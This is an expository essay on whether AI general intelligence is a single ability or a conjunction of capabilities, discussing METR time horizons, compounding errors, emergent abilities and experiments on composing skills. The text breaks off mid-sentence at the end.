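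Tuning can have a similar effect. A laboratory that prepares its models carefully for one popular benchmark probably does so for others, which would raise its models' scores on all of them together. Researchers could check this by writing new questions on the same subjects. If the correlations were much weaker on the new questions, much of the original general factor would have come from preparation for the tests.

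Some of the overlap could also come from a bottleneck like the one in process overlap theory. Most benchmarks require a model to understand written instructions and answer in a particular format. A model that is bad at this would lose marks in both history and mathematics, regardless of its ability in either subject.

These explanations can all be true at once, and some of them are compatible with a real general ability. A larger network might learn methods of reasoning that help with many subjects. To show this, researchers would have to identify those methods inside the network and find that disabling them harms performance across those subjects, since correlations between finished models can't establish it.

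### Comparing humans with chimpanzees

Another argument for general intelligence compares humans with chimpanzees rather than people with one another. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet humans can learn a far wider range of things. Beavers build dams and bees build hives by instinct, but people learned to build dams and spacecraft without an evolved instinct for either. According to this argument, humans outperform chimpanzees at so many unfamiliar tasks that those tasks must share some mental work that humans do better.

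On this view, studying IQ to understand general intelligence is like studying why some pigeons fly faster than others in order to build the first aeroplane. It would be more useful to ask how birds stay in the air at all. This is a good objection to relying on the general factor, because a capability that all healthy humans share, such as colour vision in the matrix puzzles, would hardly affect differences among them.

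Ilić and Gignac cite studies that found general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer. A species can therefore have a general factor without anything like the human range of abilities, so the factor can't be what separates humans from other animals.

The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that human learning is unusually general, but much weaker evidence that a single ability makes it general. Humans also differ from chimpanzees in having language, longer childhoods and skilled hands, and in building on the knowledge of earlier generations. No individual could invent a spacecraft alone. With only two species to compare and so many differences between them, we can't tell which differences were necessary or whether they worked only in combination.

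The argument doesn't require a single ability. The human advantage could come from new mental processes, improvements to old ones and a larger brain acting together. That would fit a conjunctive model, and it would also allow for a mind that learns as broadly as a human but performs worse at most things.

Even if people use the same mental abilities for many tasks, other systems don't have to do those tasks the same way. People use general skills such as planning and concentration to play Go, but a narrow program can beat the best human players.

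## How does success change when a task needs many things to go right?

Suppose a task succeeds only if every part of it succeeds. If the parts are independent, so that success on one makes success on another neither more nor less likely, the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances for its parts. An agent with a 90% chance on each part gets past the first part nine times in ten, and past the second on nine-tenths of those occasions, which leaves 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. With n equally reliable parts, each with a chance p, the product rule gives

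P(task) = pⁿ

| Reliability of each part | 10 parts | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | Almost 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

If a task has ten parts and an agent independently succeeds at each 90% of the time, it completes the whole task only about 35% of the time, whereas the minimum rule would predict 90%. An agent can therefore fail often at long tasks even when it has no serious weakness in any part.

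The rule also makes steady progress look sudden. If the reliability of ten parts rises from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, success on the whole task goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11%, 35% and finally 100%. The first step adds half a percentage point and the last adds 65. (Researchers dispute how many of the sudden jumps in AI models' scores have this explanation.)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to calculate the number of steps at which success falls to 50%, which is ln 0.5 ÷ ln p, where p is the reliability of each step. That is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a single-step benchmark, therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

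### Time horizons and half-lives

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures AI agents (language models that can take actions, such as running code) by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on tasks that mostly involve software, has each agent attempt every task several times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the horizon is a measure of how long the task takes a person. The 50% horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026.

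METR counts work as one task only if it can't easily be split into separate pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents do worse on longer tasks because they have a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. By the product rule, the chance of completing a task is then the chances of getting through each minute multiplied together. An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks would complete a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the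 whole task.

The model makes a prediction that METR's data can test. If h is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t ÷ h). This equals 0.8 when

t ÷ h = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, METR had estimated 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise.

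Claude Opus 4.5 fitted the prediction much less well. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes. Opus 4.5 was not the only exception. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had already reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

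### Why the 80% horizon is so short

One explanation is that the failure rate is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Suppose an agent's half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 80% at 21 minutes and 50% at 118 minutes. The ratio of these times is 0.18, instead of the 0.32 that a single constant rate would give. Failures on the hard tasks pull the overall success rate below 80% early, and successes on the easy ones then keep it near 50% for a long time.

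Ord pointed out this possibility in a footnote. It also makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes an agent's success rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length from its success rate across all tasks of that length. The choice between them changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

METR's way of fitting the curve can widen the gap too. METR assumes that

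success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1. The figures for Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58, a shallow curve.

A few failures on very easy tasks are enough to make the curve shallow, because a steep curve would imply that such failures almost never happen. METR (2026) showed this in a note on its modelling assumptions by changing only Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, so that every attempt succeeded. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about a tenth to more than a fifth.

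Two other problems push 80% horizons down. Until March 2026, METR's calculation penalized steep curves, which METR now describes as a mistake. Its first estimate for Opus 4.5, published in December 2025, predates the correction. The human times are also noisy, and METR thinks correcting for this might raise 80% horizons by around 20%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

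The 93-minute prediction is very uncertain because it depends on the 50% horizon. When METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, it noted that the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks was 4.4 times the estimate. The gap between 93 and 27 minutes is good evidence against one constant rate for all tasks, but weak evidence about what happens within a task.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

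Ord has since given up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve with an extra parameter, k. The failure rate stays constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Even a k of 0.6 would give Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and Ord wrote that he found the model's results puzzling.

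Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord's new conclusion doesn't follow from these curves. In the example with two half-lives, most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind of task, so the failure rate seems to fall with length even though it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that a mixture of constant failure rates can reproduce any METR curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 0.09, so its curve can be reproduced this way.

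Repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent's failure rate changes during the task. If an agent's chance of success halves with every hour of task length, it has a 1/2 chance of completing a one-hour task and a 1/4 chance of completing it in both of two separate runs. Its chance of completing a two-hour version once is also 1/4. These two chances are equal for any half-life, so they are also equal on average across tasks with different half-lives. So if failure rates are constant within tasks, agents should succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task about as often as they succeed in one run of a two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, the single task with the same success rate is longer than two hours, and if the rate rises, it is shorter.

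For the strongest models in METR's data, the matching length was typically 80 to 85 minutes. In the main analyses, Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate and some evidence of a rising one. The evidence for a rise is fragile, because none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise in METR's newer set of tasks when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao is the preprint's only author and did much of the derivation and drafting with AI tools, so the results need independent checking.

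Short tasks are a more direct problem for the assumption of a constant failure rate per minute of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 newer tasks from AI agents' results and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Under Ord's original rule, an agent that completes 95% of two-minute tasks should complete only 46% of 30-minute ones.

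### Accidental errors and missing skills

The short matching length has another possible explanation. If an agent either always or never solves a given task, it succeeds on both of two attempts as often as on one, and the matching length for a one-hour task is one hour. Real agents partly behave this way. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if success depended only on task length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

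Retrying can fix random errors but not a missing skill. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of steps. The first makes a random error one time in ten. The second always succeeds on nine-tenths of the steps but lacks a skill that the rest require. If both can tell when they have failed and retry once, the first agent's success rate rises to 99% and the second's stays at 90%. On tasks with ten steps, the retry would raise the first agent's completion rate from 35% to 90%.

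METR's November 2026 update may show an example of a missing skill. The models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Retrying would not help an agent that fails every task of this type.

Retrying also depends on noticing the error. In *ASIWorld* (2026), agents had to survive in a simulated world that kept running. Most eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after many attempts, but they struggled with work that had several stages when no error message prompted them. Ten of the agent set-ups completed all three steps of farming, but none cooked more than one basic type of meal.

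Because agents can recover from failures, the number of actions in a run is a poor guide to how many things had to go right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. It also describes a run of 98 actions in which only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. Many of the other 96 could have gone wrong without doing any harm.

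### When one error leads to another

Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first word, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the 15th word. With a constant reliability of 99% per word, it would have taken 69 words to reach that failure rate. The models became less reliable on single turns as the task went on, and not just because they inherited wrong totals. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had.

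Accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain either no errors or a chosen share of them. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the record had no errors, so length mattered, and it was lower still when the record had more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 if the record was correct, but errors in the record made them less accurate too. Errors probably have this effect because pretraining teaches a model to continue text the way it began.

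Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem. At turn 100, the versions of Qwen3 trained to do this were equally accurate whether the record of their earlier answers was correct or full of wrong answers. Removing the earlier turns helped the models that didn't reason first.

Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column shows the constant reliability per word that the product rule would require:

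| Model | Longest list | Implied reliability per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 99.81% |

GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as another model could, although their success rates per word differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. These are models from 2025, and the task is artificial. METR would not count it as a long task, because several people could each add up part of the list.

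Compounding errors can't explain every failure on a sequence. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that controls a body and can reliably move one coloured cube, but fails completely when a task requires three steps in a row. If it succeeded at 95% of single moves and the moves were independent, it would complete all three 86% of the time. Complete failure suggests that the sequence requires something the single moves don't, such as allowing for how one move changes the next. Agents that use websites can handle a similar number of steps.

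Some remedies break up the conjunction. *Staying on Task* (2026) found that confusing input formats, difficult items and long contexts all cause failures on long jobs, and recommends numbering the inputs, saving the output in chunks and splitting the work into smaller units. A mistake then spoils only one chunk, which someone can check and redo without losing the rest of the job.

### Many steps, few capabilities

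GPT-5's list of 2,176 words required thousands of steps but only two main abilities, looking up a number and adding it. A task can therefore need a very large number of steps to go right without needing many capabilities.

Lacking a single capability can still make an agent fail most long tasks. If tasks are random mixtures of 20 equally common kinds of step, an agent that is perfect at 19 kinds and always fails at the other will complete 60% of ten-step tasks (0.95¹⁰) but only 8% of 50-step tasks (0.95⁵⁰). This is a better argument for the conjunctive view than the comparison with an engine, because it explains how a system that excels at nearly everything could fail at most large projects. But it holds only if the agent can't replace the steps it fails at, avoid them or give them to someone else.

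It also supports the task claim more than the definitional one. In METR's data, skilled people often failed at long tasks too, succeeding about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and a little over 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. If general intelligence required completing long conjunctions alone and without error, few people would have it. People complete large projects by checking their work and sharing it with others who have the skills they lack.

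## Do general abilities emerge from simpler skills?

On the conjunctive view, general intelligence is assembled from parts. Many researchers say instead that it emerges, but they use the word for two different claims: that an ability appears suddenly as models grow, and that nobody could predict the ability from the simpler skills behind it.

Of the claims about emergence, only the one about prediction conflicts with the view that general intelligence is a conjunction of capabilities. If the chance of completing a task is the product of the chances of completing each part, a task with many parts should show sudden gains even when each part improves gradually. But if a system can have every part and still lack the general ability, a list of capabilities leaves something out.

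### Sudden gains and how to score them

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) popularized the claim that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it, larger models had it, and its appearance could not be predicted from the trend among the smaller models. It listed 137 examples. In three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

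Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring caused the jumps. Most tests of arithmetic give no credit for an answer with four correct digits out of five, so steady progress on single digits can look like a sudden gain on whole answers. When they rescored OpenAI's GPT-3 models by how many fragments of each answer would have to change to make it correct, the improvement looked smooth. They also blamed small tests. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions, so the ability seems to appear suddenly when a larger model scores 5%.

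Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the correct text, usually fell smoothly on their tasks even when accuracy jumped. However, performance on a few tasks, including translation from French to English, jumped even when scored with partial credit.

Berti and colleagues think that Schaeffer and colleagues went too far. They point out that a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. This is a good objection to using partial credit to measure arithmetic, since someone who needs a correct sum gains nothing from three correct digits. It is a weaker objection to using partial credit for forecasts, because a developer can still use the score to predict that the ability will emerge.

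Later work has shifted the debate from how models are scored to how they are trained. Du and colleagues (2024) tested three models of different sizes at many points during training. On several benchmarks, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, after which performance rose abruptly. The jumps remained when the scores reflected a model's confidence as well as its final answer. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the text, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share it began to learn them, and the change was sharp even when measured by the loss.

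Zhao and colleagues (2026), who did not do the work on METR's data, offer an explanation that reconciles much of this. They trained 200 to 250 small networks at each of several sizes on tasks such as counting. Near the size where the ability appeared, networks of the same size fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that had not, depending on the random numbers at the start of training. The chance that a network learned the task rose smoothly with size. A developer who trains one expensive model per size may therefore see a real jump that an average over many runs would smooth out.

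Average performance across many published models also changes smoothly. Sun and Wang (2025) examined two sets of language models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, on 12 benchmarks in total and found no sharp transition on any of them. So scoring explains some of the sudden gains, and training can produce others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested, which seems fair.

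None of this establishes whether an ability is more than the sum of simpler ones. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that researchers also call an ability emergent just because nobody trained the model for it. Berti and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that neither a smooth nor an abrupt curve can show emergence as physicists and biologists use the term. Showing it would require finding a compact mechanism inside the network that predicts the behaviour without reference to the individual connections. Researchers have looked for such mechanisms behind only a few of the 137 abilities.

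### Waiting for the last part

A small experiment with images shows how an ability can appear suddenly and still be predictable from its parts. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained an image generator on simple figures that varied in shape, colour and size. Each attribute had two options, which gives eight combinations. The training images included only a starting combination and the three that differ from it in one attribute. If the starting combination is a large red circle, for example, the training images also include a small red circle, a large blue circle and a large red triangle, but not a small blue triangle.

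The generator learned to draw the missing combinations. Its success rate on them stayed low until it had learned every attribute involved, then rose quickly. The success rate on a combination was roughly the product of the rates on its attributes. The gain would have looked sudden to someone who watched only the finished figures, but someone who tracked the three attributes could have predicted it.

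This supports the conjunctive view, but in a setting that favours it. The training data described each attribute separately, and the attributes hardly interact, since a triangle has the same outline whether it is red or blue. In most reasoning tasks, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so a system also has to connect the steps correctly.

### Deriving combined skills from falling loss

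In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) study mathematically whether large language models should be able to combine skills. They assume that each piece of text draws on several skills, picked at random from a large set, and comes with questions that test whether a reader has understood it. A model's competence at a skill is the share of these questions it answers correctly across all the text that needs the skill. Its competence at a combination of skills is the share it answers correctly across all the text that needs every skill in the combination.

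Arora and Goyal also assume that the model's error rate on the questions falls in proportion to its excess loss, the part of the loss that better prediction could remove. They take as given the measured scaling laws, which describe how excess loss falls as models and their training data grow.

Arora and Goyal's key step is to treat m randomly chosen pieces of text as one long piece. If the model fails on a share θ of single pieces, it fails somewhere in at most a share mθ of the long ones. So if θ falls to 1/m of its old value, the model fails on long pieces no more often than it used to fail on single ones. They show that its guaranteed competence at combinations of m skills is then at least as high as its guaranteed competence at single skills was before.

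Under one well-known scaling law, giving a model ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text roughly halves its excess loss. Each such increase should therefore double the number of skills that the model can combine at a given level of competence. A model couldn't do this by memorising examples, because 1,000 skills form about 8 trillion combinations of five, far too many for the training text to cover well.

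On this account, a model doesn't have to learn combining as a separate skill, because competence at combinations follows from the falling loss. But the result assumes that text mixes skills at random, and in real text some pairs of skills, such as knitting and tax law, rarely occur together. The result also applies only to text like the training text, which already requires several skills at once, so it doesn't cover a model that has practised each skill alone.

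### Learning f and g separately

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that case directly in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters, for example by reordering or filtering them, and gave each a meaningless name such as func_16. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 until it could predict each function's output without seeing its definition.

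In a second stage, they trained copies of this model in different ways, using only some of the functions. They tested the copies on nested functions such as func_15(func_16(x)), where the output of one function is the input of the next. The tests used functions that the model had learned in the first stage but had not practised in the second.

| Second-stage training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
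|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions for pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | About 30% |

The first row matters most for the conjunctive view. This copy was about 90% accurate on single functions, so the product rule predicts 81% on pairs and 73% on triples. It scored far lower, although it had all the component skills. Many of its mistakes came from ignoring the nesting or misunderstanding how the functions were related.

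Reinforcement learning on pairs reduced these mistakes, and the model could then solve longer chains than any it had practised, including 15% of chains of four. After this training, 55% of its failures came from getting a single function wrong. But it still did worse on longer chains than the product rule predicts. Its 64% score on pairs implies about 80% per function, which would give 51% on triples and 41% on chains of four. Keeping track of the chain itself apparently became harder as the chain grew.

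The model had probably seen many nested functions in computer code during pretraining, so it may have learned to apply a familiar procedure to functions it had previously used only one at a time, rather than learning to combine functions from scratch. In either case, knowing the individual functions wasn't enough for it to combine them.

### Harder combinations in mathematics

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in mathematics. It used 40 templates to generate problems in areas such as algebra and geometry. For each test of combination, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on two skills separately, then gave it problems that needed both.

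The training often worked well on the separate skills. For instance, accuracy on problems about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%. On problems that combined two skills, the gain was usually about 6 points or less. Two pairs gained more, 7.5 and 15 points, but replacing either skill in a pair with a similar one substantially reduced the gain.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model failed because its training never rewarded it for combining skills, which fits their result with single functions. Another possible explanation in some cases is that the model had not mastered the individual skills. Its accuracy on one kind of pattern-matching problem rose only from 6% to 22%, so failure on a harder problem that included it would not be surprising.

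The other is that some problems demand more than the two skills. One published example asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1. The matching practice problems ask for the highest common factor of two whole numbers and for the real roots of a polynomial. But x² + 1 has no real roots, so a solver who lists the real roots of both polynomials will find none in common. The solver also has to see that polynomials have factors much as numbers do. A mathematician might find this idea obvious, but it goes beyond using the two practised skills in sequence.

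A separate set of OMEGA problems required a different method from the one the model had practised, and accuracy on most of them stayed near zero. The model solved 70% of the matrix-rank problems in this set before training but 40% afterwards, because practice had strengthened the usual method and weakened the alternatives.

### Where does the ability to combine come from?

Newer experiments show that practice in combining skills helps, but their results differ on which kind of training provides it. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that learned two operations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Without those shorter chains, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the models could solve the problems separately.

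In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) go further and conclude that the ability comes from fine-tuning alone. In their experiments with short programs, a handful of examples that allowed no shortcuts was enough to produce it, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. They found that reinforcement learning preserved the ability but did not extend it to longer combinations. This conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model gained little from fine-tuning on pairs and a lot from reinforcement learning.

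Part of the disagreement may come from what each model could do beforehand. Reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen if the model never succeeds. The model in Yuan and colleagues' experiment could already solve some pairs, though not many. A model that has never combined two operations may need a few worked examples first. The type of fine-tuning example could also matter, since Ma and Anand found no benefit from examples that a model could solve without doing every step.

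Models with more relevant experience show a smaller gap. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports tests on chains of three maths problems, in which solving one problem supplies a value for the next. Models trained with reinforcement learning on ordinary problems already solved 40% to 70% of the chains. Training on chains of two raised the score from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. Ordinary maths problems have several steps, so these models had probably practised combining steps before any training on chains.

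The order of the steps matters too. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to build expressions of shapes they had never seen. They learned balanced expressions such as (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) before lopsided ones, and stayed weak at expressions like 2 × (3 + (4 × 5)), where most of the calculation is on the right. This may be because a model that writes from left to right has to commit to the first number before it has worked out the rest.

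### Is combining one more item on the list?

A defender of the conjunctive view can also require the ability to combine skills. This ability would have to be general, because nobody could list the combinations one by one. Yuan and colleagues' 25 functions alone make 625 pairs and 15,625 triples, if functions can repeat.

Some evidence supports a general ability of this kind. After learning to nest string functions, the model in that experiment solved 35% of Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty, without any practice at combining steps in Countdown. But it could do this only if it had already learned Countdown's basic operations. Neither the basic operations nor the ability to combine them was enough alone, as we would expect if general intelligence is a conjunction of capabilities.

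However, the new item would differ from the others because it would be a way of using them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) identifies two things a model must do to learn a combined task from examples in its prompt: recognise that the task is a combination, and match each skill to the right step. Both are much like the executive processes in process overlap theory. Models did them with varying success, depending on the length and shape of the combination.

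Hendrycks and colleagues score ten domains but don't separately score the ability to combine skills, although some of their tasks, such as planning a trip, require it. A system could do well on tests of separate skills and still do poorly on work that combines them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, so it may be the better way to build systems that can do both.

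### One algorithm that a system has or lacks

If using other skills well is so important, perhaps that is what general intelligence is. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, defends a strong version of this idea in a 2023 post, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. He argues that general intelligence is a single algorithm that a system either has or lacks.

The algorithm Ruthenis has in mind is a way of planning with any concept, including one the mind has just constructed. Suppose you forgot everything about noughts and crosses, then heard the rules and had an hour to think before playing someone who moves at random. You would probably win easily, because you could work out from the rules alone that the centre square is valuable. Ruthenis thinks animals lack this ability and have to learn from experience what to do with a new concept.

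He supports the claim with two analogies. Some capabilities are all-or-nothing, such as Turing-completeness, which is a data-manipulating system's ability to compute anything a Turing machine can. And some can take only one form, such as consistent reasoning, where a few simple requirements lead to the rules of probability and no others.

If Ruthenis is right, a list of capabilities describes what general intelligence can do, not what it is made of. Separate projects that succeeded would also converge because they shared an algorithm, not because they had to meet many demands at once. But the analogies show only that a capability can work this way, and intelligence may not.

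A commenter called cfoster0 used the first analogy to argue against him. Turing-completeness is a very low threshold, which ordinary computers crossed decades ago. Programmers have since combined them with many planning algorithms without a sudden leap to general intelligence. On this view, most progress comes from accumulating better concepts and strategies. Humans pulled ahead of other animals because language and culture let them pool what they learned, not because they had a different algorithm.

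Ruthenis replied that language and culture would be useless to a mind that couldn't plan with the new concepts they supply. cfoster0 answered that other animals also form abstract concepts and learn by watching one another, so the extra algorithm explains nothing that language and culture don't. As in the earlier comparison with chimpanzees, the gap between species doesn't show what caused it.

The analogy is also weak because Turing-completeness concerns what a system could compute with unlimited time and memory. Two systems can both be Turing-complete even if one takes a second to finish a computation and the other takes a billion years. Much of what people mean by intelligence is that difference. Chollet, for instance, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, which is a matter of degree.

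A sharp threshold also doesn't require a new algorithm. Another commenter suggested thinking of general intelligence as a sum of the form

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

which is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9, and infinite when r reaches 1. If each idea leads on average to r further ideas, a steady increase in r would have modest effects for a long time and then enormous ones. The result would look like the arrival of something new, although the process had only become slightly more productive.

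### What later models show

Ruthenis applied his theory to the language models of 2023 and claimed that they had "zero fluid intelligence", meaning that they could not develop new ways of thinking about an unfamiliar problem. A model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 could calculate 3 + vulpnftj, but he thought it was only filling a slot in a template for equations. He suspected that everything these models did was a more elaborate version of this.

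One reader predicted instead that good tests would show a modest amount of fluid intelligence, which would grow gradually. Later results fit this prediction better. The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores described earlier came in large steps, but no model went from nothing to human level at once. The experiments with nested functions also suggest an ability that comes in degrees, since the model solved many unseen pairs, fewer triples and even fewer chains of four.

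These results don't refute Ruthenis, because he allows for a weak general intelligence that has the algorithm but rarely uses it. He says such a system would be hard to distinguish from the outside from one with a very large stock of templates. Any new puzzle might resemble something in the training data. Inventing a new field of science would be convincing, but most people couldn't do that either.

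This makes his claim hard to refute, but it also means he can't cite the behaviour of existing models as strong evidence for it. Researchers could test it by removing a whole field, such as probability theory, from the training data of models of increasing size, then giving each model the gambling problems that first led people to develop the field. If larger models rediscovered steadily more of it, that would count against a single algorithm that a system either has or lacks. A sudden jump from rediscovering almost none of the field to rediscovering most of it would be better evidence for one, especially if researchers could also find the responsible part of the network and show that the model failed without it.

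## Does training one capability improve the others?

If general intelligence were a single algorithm, as Ruthenis argues, developers would have to build only one thing. Similarly, other researchers think that one kind of training, taken far enough, would produce every capability on the list without developers targeting each one separately.

### One kind of training for everything

In the best-known version, *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise reward, so an agent that learns to earn enough reward would pick up the abilities in the process. According to a review by Wang, also titled *Reward is Enough*, their list of abilities includes perception, knowledge, language, social intelligence and generalisation. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to recognise dirty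 plates, remember where they go and understand what people ask of it.

Course slides from McGill University contrast this with the usual approach, in which researchers give each ability its own goal, such as recognising objects. That approach has produced good specialised systems, but they have been very difficult to combine.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is almost too vague to mean anything, and that Silver and colleagues repeat it without specific evidence. Another reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, objects to using a single number as the reward. This is again the problem of combining scores, because a robot rewarded for the average of cleanliness and safety can make up for broken plates by cleaning faster.

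A second argument is that understanding a subject helps a model predict text about it. Knowing physics, for example, helps it predict the next line of a physics solution, and understanding people helps it predict what a character in a novel will say. Since people write about nearly everything they know, a perfect predictor of text would have to understand nearly everything too. But no real model is perfect. A model can predict much of a text from grammar and common phrases, and it is hard to say how much understanding it would need to predict better.

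Predicting text perfectly might then be an AI-complete problem, meaning that only a system with human-level general intelligence could fully solve it. But a task that requires every capability can still be a poor way to teach them. Running a hospital takes many skills, but a beginner who tried to learn them by running one would not learn many.

In *Visual General Intelligence* (2026), Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues ask whether vision could be another route. Google DeepMind lists this white paper among its publications, but only one of the 21 authors, Robert Geirhos, gives DeepMind as his affiliation. The paper collects conflicting personal opinions.

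Geirhos argues for training large models to generate video. A model that only labels pictures can learn to answer "cow" whenever a picture contains grass. A model that generates the scene has to get the cow, the grass and the shadows right, so it can't rely on the grass alone. He cites Google's video model Veo 3, which could outline objects and solve some mazes without being trained for either task.

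Deva Ramanan, another contributor, bets that intelligence won't be only visual. He points out that most walking robots use no camera and rely on sensors that track their own bodies, and that people can find a key in their pocket by touch. Yuki Asano's view is close to the construction claim. He would start with vision and add language later, but he expects the system to need distinct parts for perception, memory and action.

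If two or more of these routes were each enough, development would be disjunctive:

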